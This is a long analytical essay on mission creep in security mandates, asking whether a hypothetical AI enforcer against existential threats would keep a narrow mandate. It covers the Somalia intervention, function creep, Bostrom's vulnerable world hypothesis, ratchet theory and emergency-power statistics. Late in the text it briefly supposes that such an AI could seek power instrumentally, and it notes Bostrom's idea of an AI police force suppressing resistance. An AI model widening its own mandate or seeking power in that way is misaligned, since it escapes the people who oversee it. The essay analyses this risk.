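# Mission creep in security mandates, from catastrophe prevention to general control

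## What mission creep is and why an AI enforcer raises it

Mission creep is the gradual widening of a body's mandate beyond the purpose that justified it. A mandate defines what the body's power is for, whom the body may act against, what it may do to them and when it must stop.

Governments often grant security powers after a catastrophe or in fear of one, and critics often charge that the powers then spread to ordinary crime, politics and administration. This spread is called mission creep. It is also a concern for an AI enforcer, a proposed advanced AI system with the power to detect and stop existential threats worldwide. Existential threats are dangers that could kill all of humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. No government has put this proposal into practice. Anyone who favors an AI enforcer because it would act only against such threats is assuming that its mandate would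 stay narrow. How safe that assumption is depends partly on how often earlier mandates stayed narrow, and under what conditions.

### Somalia and the four parts of a mandate

The phrase "mission creep" comes from the military. Its earliest known appearances in print date from 1993, when Jim Hoagland, a Washington Post columnist, used it in April and July about the international intervention in Somalia. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's official history, *The Effort to Save Somalia*, General Joseph Hoar, who commanded US forces in the region, warned that September that without a change of strategy American troops would have to stay indefinitely, with a "potential for additional mission creep". The word "additional" was apt, because the mandate had by then widened in all four of its parts.

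American troops landed in Somalia in December 1992 to protect relief convoys during a famine. In March 1993 the UN Security Council widened the mission by passing Resolution 814, under which a UN force would take over and help rebuild the country. According to Time's *Somalia*, the new tasks included setting up regional councils with a view to nationwide elections. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Pull Out of Somalia*, an advocacy paper, treats the resolution as the end of the relief stage.

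Planners had expected the UN force to face bandits, but its targets changed over the summer. On 5 June militiamen loyal to the warlord Mohammed Farah Aideed ambushed a Pakistani convoy in Mogadishu, the capital, and killed twenty-four soldiers. The next evening the Security Council passed Resolution 837, which authorized "all necessary measures" against those responsible. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had asked that the text not name Aideed, and it did not. Eleven days later the UN's envoy declared Aideed an outlaw, and the UN offered $25,000 for information leading to his capture. By mid-August a committee of senior officials in Washington wanted his lieutenants arrested too.

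The methods expanded along with the mandate. In the first months the American commander had his troops confiscate only the weapons that threatened relief convoys, because he feared that house-to-house disarmament would never end. In June gunships destroyed arms caches. On 12 July American forces attacked one of Aideed's command centers and killed clan elders, without the loudspeaker warnings that aircraft had given people nearby before earlier attacks. In late August 440 troops of Task Force Ranger, a special operations unit, arrived to capture Aideed.

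The mission also grew longer. In May, President Clinton had called for plans to withdraw the American quick reaction force that summer. On 27 August his defense secretary, Les Aspin, announced that it would stay until violence in Mogadishu had ended, the faction leaders had surrendered their heavy weapons and a national police force was at work in the major towns. He set no date for meeting these conditions. In October eighteen American soldiers died in a firefight in Mogadishu, and US forces left early the next year.

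### Function creep, and a word that accuses

Scholars of technology and surveillance use the term "function creep" for the same widening in a data system, as when a city buys cameras to catch terrorists and later uses them to fine drivers. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term but nobody had written a paper on the concept itself. He defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity".

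Under that definition, the change is transformative because the system ends up doing a different kind of thing, whereas an ordinary upgrade would have it do more of the same. It is imperceptible because each step looks like a small extension of the last. These two features make it contestable, because people who would have objected to the new use if asked never had the chance.

Koops also asks why people say "creep" rather than "innovation". "Creep" is pejorative and suggests slowness, stealth and uncanniness. People use it in a debate to point out that a change that looked continuous was a change in kind, and to demand the discussion that nobody held. *TILT seminar*, Tilburg University's summary of a talk by Koops, likewise distinguishes creep from innovation by a failure to acknowledge that the change needs discussing. "Mission creep" and "function creep" are therefore accusations, and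 anyone who makes one still has to argue that the change was one of kind and that it went undebated.

An essay from the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues that function creep is the normal way algorithmic systems operate, because the capacity to take on new functions is one of their core features. It criticizes definitions such as Koops's for tracing function creep to technical properties alone when politics also drives it. If that is right, anyone who builds a large monitoring system should expect pressure to repurpose it from the first day. But the essay is about what such systems make possible, and it doesn't count how often they are repurposed or how often a rule or a court has stopped it.

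### A test for creep

Koops's point suggests a two-step test. The first step is to compare the purpose the granting body stated at enactment with how the power has been used, as recorded in budgets, warrants, search logs, case files and the like. If the two differ, the second step is to check whether that body openly decided on the change. The change counts as mission creep unless it did, in which case the result is a new mandate, wise or foolish.

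Legality is a poor test for mission creep. *Mission Creep*, a 2025 explainer on Military.com, points out that each step in an expanding military operation may be lawful under existing authorizations, which is why no new vote takes place.

Somalia gives a mixed result on this test. The mission's use clearly differed from its stated purpose. In July the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that only $159 million of the UN's $1.5 billion budget for Somalia that year was for humanitarian work. But much of that gap came from open decisions. The Security Council voted for nation-building in Resolution 814, which US agencies had drafted, and in May the House of Representatives decisively passed a resolution that endorsed the mission and favored using American troops to support it, for several years if necessary. The hunt for Aideed seems to have been decided less openly. The Council did vote for Resolution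 837, but officials wrote it within a day, and the version that passed named nobody. Powell reluctantly recommended sending Task Force Ranger and Aspin approved it, both out of public view, and the president learned of the decision later. The usual story, that a relief operation slid into a war without anyone deciding anything, fits this last stage much better than the earlier ones.

The test is weak when a mandate's stated purpose is vague from the start. The Somali mission was supposed to create a "secure environment". The New York Review of Books recounted that the UN secretary-general believed this required disarming the factions and setting up a civil administration, while the Bush administration was unwilling to consider disarmament. When the grantors disagree about what they have granted, the first step has no fixed baseline. The second step doesn't test whether a decision was good,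 since a panicked legislature can vote openly for something terrible.

A sunset clause builds the second step into the law by ending a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In September 1993 the Senate passed a weaker measure, a resolution that Clinton should seek and obtain authorization by 15 November for the deployment to continue. The resolution was nonbinding, so the troops could have stayed even if he had ignored it.

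### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The argument that leads toward an AI enforcer is best known from philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons were gray because they require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, and concludes that cities would have been ruined even in an optimistic scenario.

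Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing illegal acts, even ones that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems among states when vital security interests are at stake. And human motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

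Bostrom sees little hope in changing people's motives. If a single person with the right knowledge can do the damage, reducing the number of people willing to do it offers little protection unless that number reaches zero. He guesses that halving it might cut the risk by 5 or 10 percent. Deterrence fails against people who do not care about punishment, and secrecy fails because others will rediscover the idea. That leaves preventive policing, which means stopping individuals or small groups before they act, with very high reliability, and global governance, which means the capacity to make states cooperate on the gravest problems even when they have strong reasons to defect. Some threats call for both. If one person could engineer a pandemic that kills billions, a single state that declined to monitor its citizens would expose everyone else.

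Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a "freedom tag", a device that everyone wears around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. It continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI algorithms classify what the wearer is doing. When something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a monitoring station, where a human officer decides whether to speak to the wearer or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Because a person makes that decision, the system stops a step short of an AI enforcer that acts on its own judgment. Bostrom calculates that it would cost about $140 per person per year and could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of global GDP.

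He then adds that at this price the tags would plausibly save money even without counting their use against catastrophe, because they would be so useful for regular law enforcement. This may be the article's most important remark for understanding mission creep. The tags are meant to protect civilization, but part of the financial case for them depends on fighting ordinary crimes such as burglary, so a finance ministry would have a reason to widen their purpose before the first tag shipped.

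Bostrom's argument does not require that widening. He says explicitly that the hypothesis supports only the capacity to suppress acts that a very large supermajority strongly condemns, and other forms of control only so far as they help create that capacity. The trouble is that the other three parts of the mandate are much broader than this purpose. The system would target everyone, its methods would include continuous recording, and it could last indefinitely, since he holds that the world becomes permanently vulnerable where no protective technology is possible. He also argues that states may have to build the system before any specific threat appears, because the warning could be as short as hours or days. A legislature would then be granting the power against a danger it could not yet describe, which would make the first step of the test very hard to apply.

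A mandate to prevent devastation, as Bostrom defines it, would reach well beyond existential threats. He counts any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. That is still a very high bar by historical standards, since 15 percent is more than double the share of the population killed by both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined.

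He concedes serious dangers. Better social control could help despots survive rebellions, and an intolerant majority could use constant surveillance to impose its views on everyone else. People who believe that everything they say is on the record may become guarded and bland. A world government would be a single point of failure, because a bad ideology that captured it might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better way. He calls even a system on standby "turnkey totalitarianism", a risk whether or not anyone intends to use it. In a note he imagines an AI police force that could suppress any resistance, freeing a ruler from the fear of revolt that now restrains rulers. He suggests that technical and institutional safeguards might make such a system somewhat resistant to misuse, but leaves open how likely this is in practice.

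Bostrom's case for preventive policing and global governance is conditional. If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, he argues, there is a strong reason to want both, and the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. People who cite the article as a call for universal surveillance omit this condition. Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He discusses the downsides of both measures only briefly, partly because he takes them to be well known, and gives no verdict on the overall balance.

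### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

Bostrom sets aside, among other considerations, how mandates behave once somebody holds them. Listing known cases is a misleading way to find out, because a scandal attracts more books than an agency that does its narrow job for thirty years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments grant a hundred narrow mandates and twenty widen badly. If journalists and historians write books about fifteen of those twenty and two of the other eighty, a reader of all seventeen books will find creep in 88 percent of them, though the true rate is 20 percent. The Military.com explainer has the same bias. Its main evidence is a handful of American interventions that all grew, including Vietnam, Somalia, Iraq and Afghanistan. It concludes that the pattern is consistent across decades, but a sample chosen for growth could hardly show anything else.

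The American-led force that ran the relief operation in Somalia kept to a narrow mandate, though few people remember this because the mandate of the UN force that followed did not stay narrow. The American-led force limited disarmament to what the convoys needed, resisted civilian officials in Washington who wanted more, and handed over to the UN on 4 May 1993, earlier than planned. By that spring, only small pockets of Somalis still needed help to avoid starvation. The Joint Chiefs rate the operation a success as humanitarian relief, but note critics' charge that its restraint left the warlords armed for the fighting that followed.

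Selection can also hide creep, because an agency that secretly widens its powers and is never caught leaves no more public trace than one that kept to its mandate. Bostrom describes a similar problem with scientists' attempts to keep dangerous findings quiet. The known attempts look half-hearted and ineffectual, he writes, but truly successful ones would not necessarily show up in the public record. The famous cases could therefore overstate or understate the rate of creep, and adding more of them does not help to tell which.

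Evidence collected for other reasons helps, but each kind has its own gaps. Cross-country data on emergency powers include forgotten emergencies but show little about how officials used the powers. Tracing a statute from enactment to use supplies that detail for one law at a time. Inquiries, audits and courts can examine secret files, though they tend to look where they already suspect trouble. Counts of the records in a police database show growth but often leave its purpose unclear. Comparisons between designs, such as the different systems governments built to trace infections in the pandemic, come closer to holding the threat constant while the rules vary. Researchers also have to seek out quiet mandates. Nuclear safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons, are the clearest example with a long record.

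## Theories of why security mandates widen or stay narrow

### The ratchet

The best-known theory of why emergency powers outlast emergencies is the ratchet effect, which the economist Robert Higgs set out in his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*. Powers grow in a crisis and afterwards shrink only part of the way back. Higgs was writing about the growth of American government in general, including its economic controls, but the same pattern could occur in a security agency.

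Higgs (2009) argues in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* that most ambitious proposals fail in normal times because they have organized opponents. In a crisis they can pass, because frightened people demand that the government "do something" and trust officials to decide what. Officials then turn to plans they already have. Higgs's example is the USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance and policing law that Congress passed weeks after the September 11, 2001 attacks. He describes it as mostly provisions that the Justice Department had long wanted. Interest groups also bring out shelved plans, and each drops its objections to the others' plans in return for getting its own.

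The new programs then become established as managers defend their budgets and the public gets used to the burdens. Higgs recalls that the young men he knew in the 1950s thought about the military draft much as they thought about the chance that a drunk driver might kill them. When the crisis ends, voters force some cuts, but each program has an "iron triangle" behind it, made up of the legislators who oversee it, the agency that runs it and the private parties who profit from it. These people would lose a great deal from cuts, while everyone else would gain a little, and people fight harder to keep a benefit than to win the same one.

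Government was already growing before the crisis, so a bigger government afterwards is not enough to show a ratchet effect. For Higgs, government must end up bigger or more powerful than it would have been if the earlier trend had continued, and that alternative cannot be observed.

Hall and Yonk (2025), in *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect*, introduce a set of papers that extend the model. One treats the United States and China as a pair in which each country's buildup serves as the other's crisis, so neither has much chance to scale back. Another traces American nuclear weapons to two successive crises, Nazi Germany and then a nuclear Soviet Union, and tries to explain why arsenals began to shrink in the mid-1960s. So even people who believe in the ratchet accept that it can reverse. The papers appeared in the journal that Higgs used to edit, which is published by a libertarian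 think tank. They are case studies and don't show how often powers ratchet.

### Agencies that need something to do

According to Higgs, when a threat fades, the people who fought it can keep their jobs by either redefining the threat or finding a new mission. The US War Finance Corporation directed capital to war industries during the First World War, and after the armistice its managers turned to financing farm exports to Europe. The Emergency Fleet Corporation, which built merchant ships to supply the war, became a government-owned shipping line. Congress authorized the shipping line in the Merchant Marine Act of 1920, so under the two-step test it was a new mandate, not mission creep.

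In *Expansion and Entrenchment of the National Security State after Crises*, political scientist Lora Anne Viola finds a similar pattern after 2001. She asks why President Obama rolled back so little of the surveillance he had promised to curb. She points to a fearful public, private contractors and bureaucrats whose programs exist largely to keep themselves going. Each group's demands strengthen the others'.

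An agency built to guard against very rare events has a harder problem, because the threat persists but almost never materializes. If the event happens once a century, the agency has nothing to show a budget committee in the other ninety-nine years, however well or badly it works. Ordinary crimes happen every day and produce arrests that officials can count, which gives them a reason to take on ordinary cases. Their motives needn't be cynical, since investigators lose their skills without cases to work on.

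### The low cost of one more use

Mandates can widen even without self-interested officials. Suppose a monitoring system has a fixed cost of F and each use costs a small extra amount, m. A single use has to be worth more than F + m to justify building the system, but once the system exists, another use only has to be worth more than m.

At Bostrom's price, "freedom tags" for 8 billion people would cost roughly $1.1 trillion a year. No government would spend that to catch shoplifters. Once the cameras are running, though, catching shoplifters takes little more than another piece of software, and a minister who refused would have to explain to shopkeepers why the footage was off limits. Shopkeepers would benefit, but the calculation leaves out the harm to the people being filmed, which doesn't appear in the agency's budget. Designers can keep the cost of adding new uses high, for instance by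 building a system that immediately discards everything except what it was built to detect.

### Ten plotters and 8 million false alarms

False alarms would also give an AI enforcer a large supply of ordinary cases. Suppose it screens 8 billion people for 10 real plotters, using a detector that catches 99 percent of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It will flag about 10 plotters and 8 million innocent people. Because plotters are so rare, only about one alarm in 800,000 will be correct, even though the detector sounds excellent.

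If each alarm took one working day to check, a single round of screening would occupy about 36,000 investigators for a year. If one in a hundred of the people flagged had committed some ordinary offense (an invented rate), investigators would find 80,000 ordinary cases and 10 plotters. Somebody would have to decide whether to ignore the ordinary cases, and an agency that needed to show results would be tempted to pursue them.

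A second test with the same accuracy would cut the false alarms to 8,000, and a third would cut them to 8 while still catching 9.7 of the ten plotters on average. This works only if the tests make independent errors, and they may not, since one unusual purchase could set off all three. Later tests may also require looking more closely at someone's home or messages. Even a detector that catches 99 percent of plotters has almost a 10 percent chance of missing at least one of the ten. If one plotter could destroy civilization, the detector's designers would want to make it more sensitive, which would flag even more innocent people.

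### Calling something an existential threat

Higgs mostly takes the crisis as given, whereas securitization theory explains how an issue comes to be treated as one. The international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Someone with authority presents an issue as an existential threat to something people value, such as the state or the nation. The speaker gains room to take measures that would normally break the rules only if the audience accepts the claim. The theory sets aside whether the threat is real, because a false claim can work as well as a true one.

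The security label is powerful because it makes some objections, such as those about civil liberties, seem like distractions. As Kreuder-Sonnen (2019) explains in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, once officials tie a measure to survival, critics can hardly contest it without contesting the threat itself. Officials usually hold most of the information about that threat, some of it secret.

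Limiting an AI enforcer's mandate to existential threats may not keep it narrow, because anyone who wanted it to act against, say, a protest movement would have a reason to describe the movement as an existential threat.

An expected-lives calculation puts the same argument in numbers. If a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, cutting its probability by one in a million saves 8,000 expected lives. Suppose the police achieve this by detaining for one day each of the 8 million innocent people the detector flagged. Those people lose about 22,000 years of liberty in total. If the 8,000 people saved would each have lived another 40 years, the policy saves 320,000 years of life. Even if a day in a cell counted as a lost day of life, the police could hold all 8 million people for two weeks and the policy would still save more life than it took. A simple cost-benefit analysis would therefore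 rule out few intrusions.

The one-in-a-million figure is the weakest part of this calculation. If the true figure were one in a billion, the expected benefit would be eight lives, and it is hard to imagine evidence that could distinguish the two. The calculation also counts only one kind of risk. If the same powers made a permanent tyranny more likely by one in a million, and a permanent tyranny were as bad as the catastrophe, the benefit would vanish. Kreuder-Sonnen notes that most theorists of emergency powers apply a test of proportionality, which allows a measure only as a last resort, when no less harmful measure could deliver the same benefits. That test would rule out the mass detention if a few thousand interviews worked equally well, but not if detention worked slightly better, because each further one-in-a-million reduction in risk is worth another 8,000 lives.

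### Sudden leaps by international organizations

A worldwide enforcer would probably need an international organization behind it. Scholars have usually explained mission creep in such organizations in two ways. In one account, officials exploit gaps in their instructions from member states. In the other, bureaucrats come to define problems in ways that require more work from their organization. Both processes are slow and hard to see.

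Kreuder-Sonnen argues that organizations gain power in crises through "authority leaps", which fit neither account. These leaps are abrupt and public, their defenders justify them as necessary, and the most powerful member states at least tolerate them. They widen the mandate, but too suddenly to count as mission creep.

His first case is the UN Security Council. Less than three weeks after the September 11 attacks, and without public debate, the Council passed Resolution 1373, which required every state to criminalize support for terrorists, freeze their funds and tighten its borders. The Council had previously responded to particular situations, but now it was in effect writing laws for the whole world, partly by imposing the terms of a treaty that only a minority of states had ratified. The United States did most of the drafting and did not have to adjust. Some governments of smaller developing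 countries used the new rules to suppress domestic opponents.

The World Health Organization (WHO) went beyond its formal powers during the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a respiratory disease that killed 774 people. The rules at the time allowed it to publish only outbreak information that the affected states had approved. It nevertheless warned travelers away from parts of China and Canada without those countries' consent, and publicly rebuked China for its handling of the outbreak.

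Both expansions lasted. The Council passed similar global legislation in 2004, 2014 and 2017. In 2005 the WHO's member states gave its director-general formal power to declare an international health emergency and recommend measures, partly because most governments thought the SARS response had worked. That decision matters for the two-step test because the WHO had widened its own mandate in 2003 without asking the states that granted it, and those states later openly agreed.

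Kreuder-Sonnen argues that leaps in authority by international organizations are especially likely to last, because the states that could reverse them are often the ones that gained from them, and any formal reversal needs the agreement of many governments. He describes this only as a tendency. He chose his cases, which also include the euro crisis bailouts, to show that leaps happen, and he notes that many other international crises produced none.

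### The case against the ratchet

The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think the ratchet, the theory that each emergency leaves the executive permanently stronger, is largely a myth. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), they defend American judges' practice of deferring to the executive in emergencies against civil libertarians who raise this objection. They argue that the theory has no mechanism that would let powers rise and prevent them from falling, and that it makes implausible assumptions about the people who consent to the change. Their reasoning seems to be that legislators who expected emergency powers to persist could refuse them or attach an end date.

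Posner and Vermeule instead attribute the growth of executive power to long-term changes in technology and population. They add that people who fear the ratchet ignore opposite trends, such as the rise of individual rights. They also argue that even if ratchets exist, they may not be bad, because the status quo sometimes ought to change.

The complaint about a missing mechanism seems too strong. Iron triangles are a mechanism, and Kreuder-Sonnen lists others, including official secrecy, deferential courts and the large majorities that repeal may require. But iron triangles explain spending programs better than legal powers. A contractor who sells cameras will lobby to keep them, while fewer people will pay to defend a looser rule for searches. Another legal scholar, Mark Tushnet, suggested that emergencies may matter because they change the constraints on decision-makers, an idea that resembles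 Higgs's logjam. Posner and Vermeule (2004) took up his objection in a reply.

Vermeule (2008) accepts that executives usually gain power in emergencies, but asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would grant. If some increase is justified after an attack, growth in executive power is not by itself evidence of a problem.

Economist Tyler Cowen raised a different objection, that Sweden has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy even though it stayed out of both world wars and had a relatively mild depression in the 1930s. This persuaded an economist writing for Econlib (2014) to abandon the ratchet theory after believing in it for more than a decade.

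The figures in Higgs's own essay for Econlib give mixed support to the idea of a wartime ratchet. Between 1913 and 1920, British government spending rose from 12.7 to 26.2 percent of GDP, while neutral Sweden's rose only from 10.4 to 10.9 percent, as the idea predicts. But Swedish spending later rose from 31 percent in 1960 to 60.1 percent in 1980, in peacetime. Wars can evidently cause a jump in government spending, but it can grow just as much without a war.

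None of this settles much about security mandates, because a mandate can widen without costing more. Higgs himself distinguishes a government's size from its scope (the number of matters it tries to control) and its power to coerce. The Social Security Act of 1935 immediately expanded the government's scope and power but had little effect on federal spending for two decades.

### Agencies that turn work down

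Political scientist James Q. Wilson, who advised an FBI director in the 1970s, argued that government executives are driven by a desire for autonomy rather than for large budgets or new powers, in a passage from his 1978 book *The Investigators* quoted by The New York Sun. A new task can threaten autonomy by bringing rivals, critics and chances to fail.

Wilson's main example is the FBI. According to the Kirkus review of his book *The Investigators*, he found that the bureau had long preferred "gangster" cases to white-collar or syndicate crime, in part because its director, J. Edgar Hoover, wanted to keep his agents away from temptation. Reason's *Getting Down to Details* notes that Wilson's later book *Bureaucracy* (1989) describes the FBI as a reluctant participant in the drug war. A longtime consultant to government agencies who writes as davekasten takes from *Bureaucracy* that bureaucracies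 want to keep doing what they already do, which usually isn't the best way to accumulate power.

If Wilson is right, then contrary to the common view, agencies don't grab every power within reach, or at least those with a settled identity don't. Their mandates can still widen, because a legislature can force a task on an unwilling agency. Executives also guard their turf, as The Regulatory Review says of Wilson's account, and an agency that defends its autonomy against rivals may defend it against inspectors too. Law & Liberty finds a tendency to stasis in *Bureaucracy*, which would make agencies as slow to drop old tasks as to take on new ones. An AI enforcer might have no such reluctance to expand, since it would have no managers worried about scandal and, some theorists argue, could have instrumental reasons to seek power.

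### What the evidence should show

The ratchet theory has had one early test. In November 2001, Hanke and Higgs warned in *Wake Up to the Law of the Ratchet* that opportunists were exploiting the new crisis and that many changes made in emergencies become permanent. Coyne and Yatsyshina later listed police powers from that period that persist, including surveillance programs, an expanded border patrol and the no-fly list. Their list is consistent with the warning, but a list of known cases can't show how often emergency powers persist. A fair test also has to specify in advance what would count against each theory.

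| Theory | What the records should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ratchet | Powers jump in a crisis and then settle above the old trend | Powers return to the old trend, or grow as fast without crises |
| Securitization | Officials call a new target a threat to survival, and exceptional measures follow if the audience agrees | Exceptional measures spread without any such claim |
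| One more use | New uses cluster where data and equipment already exist | Reuse is as common where design makes it expensive |
| Self-justification | Agencies built for rare threats take on more and more ordinary cases | Such agencies keep their funding for decades with little to show |
| Kreuder-Sonnen's authority leaps | International bodies gain power suddenly and openly, and usually keep it | The gains come slowly and out of sight, or end with the crisis |
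| Posner and Vermeule's long-term trends | Executive power follows technology and population, and some emergency powers lapse | Power jumps in emergencies and stays up, with no trend to explain it |
| Wilson's autonomy | Politicians push new tasks on agencies whose leaders resist | Agency leaders lobby for tasks far from their core work |

Several of these theories predict that powers will persist, so persistence alone can't distinguish between them. The most useful records show who asked for each change and when. Wilson's theory would have a hard time explaining a change that an agency's own leaders requested years after the crisis for an unrelated purpose. A change that legislators requested over the agency's objections would support his theory.

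## Cross-country statistics on emergency powers

A state of emergency is a legal condition that shifts power to the executive and permits limits on rights. Governments usually announce emergencies, so researchers can count them across countries and decades.

### How common emergencies are

About nine in ten national constitutions provide for states of emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) report in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* that at least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2014. During the Covid-19 pandemic, at least 125 national governments declared a health emergency.

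Countries rarely give up emergency provisions. Only seventeen have ever dropped them, and all of those except Austria eventually wrote new ones. Over time, the provisions have widened emergency powers in some ways and restricted them in others. In 1950, 59 percent of countries with emergency provisions let the head of state declare an emergency, and by 2017, 81 percent did. The average number of permitted grounds for declaring one rose from about one in 1950 to 1.7 in 2011. The share of emergency constitutions that require someone else to approve the declaration also rose, from 44 percent in 1950 to 56 percent in 2017. Between 1979 and 2017, the share of constitutions that set a time limit and let only the legislature extend it rose from 19 to 36 percent.

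### Scoring an emergency constitution

Bjørnskov and Voigt built the Index of Emergency Powers to compare constitutions. Three of its six items measure how easily the executive can declare an emergency, based on who declares it, who must approve it and on what grounds. The other three cover whether the executive may then dissolve the legislature, suspend rights, and censor the media or seize property without compensation. The index is the average of the six items, each scored from 0 (tight limits) to 1 (no effective limits).

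Suppose an invented constitution lets the prime minister declare an emergency over any threat to internal security, subject to a vote in the legislature.

| Item | Invented constitution | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares | The prime minister | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| Who approves | The legislature | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Grounds | War, disaster or internal security | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| Dissolving the legislature | Forbidden | 0 of 1 | 0 |
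| Suspending rights | Some rights | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Censorship and seizure without compensation | Neither allowed | 0 | 0 |

The score for ease of declaration is 0.67, the score for executive gains is 0.22, and the overall index is 0.44, above the average of 0.31 but well below the 0.71 of Hungary's 2011 constitution. The index would rise to 0.61 if the drafters deleted the vote in the legislature, or if they kept the vote but let the prime minister dissolve the legislature. Few constitutional lawyers would call those two changes equally dangerous, but the economists weight all items equally because no accepted theory supplies better weights.

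Democracies and autocracies both average 0.31 on Bjørnskov and Voigt's index of constitutional emergency powers. They suggest that autocrats may overstep their constitutions without political consequences. The index covers only constitutions, so a change in ordinary law such as the USA PATRIOT Act would not affect a country's score. None of its six items records who can end an emergency, the information most needed to test for a ratchet, in which emergency powers outlast the emergency.

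### More power, more deaths

In an earlier study, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, asked whether stronger emergency powers save lives. They looked only at natural disasters because governments can provoke other crises, such as riots. Their data cover 1990 to 2011 and include only years in which a disaster affected at least one in a thousand of a country's people. The sample has up to 1,511 observations from 122 countries, and governments declared an emergency in 23 percent of these disaster years.

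The study used a regression to estimate how the logarithm of the number of people killed varied with each measured factor while holding the others constant. The factors included the two halves of the index, the number of people affected, national income, population, type of government, region and the previous year's deaths.

Deaths were higher where the constitution gave the executive more to gain, and the power to suspend rights accounted for most of this association. The outcome is a logarithm, so differences in the index multiply deaths instead of adding to them. Letting the invented constitution's prime minister dissolve the legislature would raise its gains score from 0.22 to 0.56. If the coefficient on executive gains were 1 (also an invented figure), expected deaths would then rise by about 40 percent.

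Ease of declaration had no significant overall link with deaths, but in earthquakes, floods and similar disasters, more people died where declaring an emergency was easy. The paper states that when it is particularly easy, 15 percent of the people affected die. This is hard to believe, since most people affected by a flood survive it. The figure seems to be an elasticity misread as a death rate. In a model with deaths and people affected both in logarithms, a coefficient of 0.15 would mean that a disaster affecting 10 percent more people kills about 1.5 percent more.

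The findings on rights and civil conflict are less firm than the finding on deaths because the paper's sections report them differently. According to the abstract, basic rights suffered more where declaring an emergency was easier. The results section instead emphasizes that governments repressed physical integrity rights, such as freedom from torture, more heavily after serious disasters where the executive had more to gain. It also links easier declaration with less civil conflict, but the conclusion links it with more.

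### Pretext or weak state

Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power. Censorship, for example, does little to help disaster victims but can help a president stay in office. They cite Rafael Trujillo, who declared martial law and imposed "emergency taxes" after a hurricane struck the Dominican Republic, and went on to build one of the region's longest dictatorships. They found that regulation and government spending grew more after disasters where the constitution gave the executive more power.

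They found the same pattern whether or not the government had declared an emergency, which counts against this explanation. If leaders were exploiting emergency powers, the extra deaths should be concentrated where leaders had activated those powers. The researchers reply that their estimates for declared emergencies are imprecise, perhaps because some governments use the powers well and others abuse them. That is possible, but the pretext explanation still lacks direct support.

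A rival explanation is that weak states tend to have both more disaster deaths and broader emergency powers. A country with poor hospitals and unenforced building codes will lose more people in an earthquake, and the same weak institutions may have let a past president write himself sweeping powers. The paper controls for income and region, and the result holds when the rich OECD countries are excluded. It also shows that disaster-prone countries do not have more permissive constitutions, and it concludes that its estimates are evidence of causal effects. But countries don't adopt emergency provisions at random, even if earthquakes strike at random. The method assumes that unmeasured national traits, such as corruption, are unrelated to those provisions, and this assumption fails if the weak-state explanation is right.

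Comparing each country with itself before and after a constitutional change would control for stable national traits, but constitutions change so rarely that this is difficult. Even a clean causal estimate would not establish intent, because a government that censors the press in panic and one that planned to all along could produce the same data. Earlier studies also give reason for caution. Davenport (1996) found less repression where constitutions had emergency provisions, while Keith and Poe (2004) found more human rights abuse where those provisions constrained the executive more tightly.

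### Emergencies that broke the rules

Legal hurdles seem to affect how often governments declare some kinds of emergency but not others. In a chapter of their 2024 book, *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that easier rules were associated with more emergencies over natural disasters but not over political turmoil. Economic crises made emergencies over turmoil more likely. This suggests that procedure alone may not keep a power narrow, since governments are probably most tempted to misuse a declaration during unrest.

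In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (2022), Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali classified 115 of 853 emergency declarations, about 13 percent, as unlawful. They counted an emergency as unlawful if the government had no legal right to declare it, broke the constitution while it was in force, or kept it going past the constitutional limit. The last of these is the closest that any of these datasets comes to recording a mandate that expanded beyond its terms.

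Unlawful emergencies were more likely after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and more likely under autocracies than democracies. Among 97 emergencies declared over domestic events, they were also more common in countries in recession and where the constitution listed more grounds for an emergency. Surprisingly, they were more common where a second legislative chamber had to approve the declaration. One possible reason is that a government in a hurry is more likely to break a rule when there are more rules to follow.

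The 13 percent therefore does not measure how often mission creep occurs. A constitution that lets the president do anything is almost impossible to violate, so countries with the strictest constitutions can look worst. A government can also use a flood emergency against its critics without being counted among the 115, if its constitution is vague enough to allow it.

The pandemic reversed one of these findings. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies. Unlawful behavior was also more likely where the rule of law was stronger and where emergency provisions were more permissive. Perhaps democracies have more rules that a lockdown can break, and independent courts that will rule against the government. An autocracy that already bans public gatherings has little need to break its constitution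 to stop them.

### Emergencies and democratic decline

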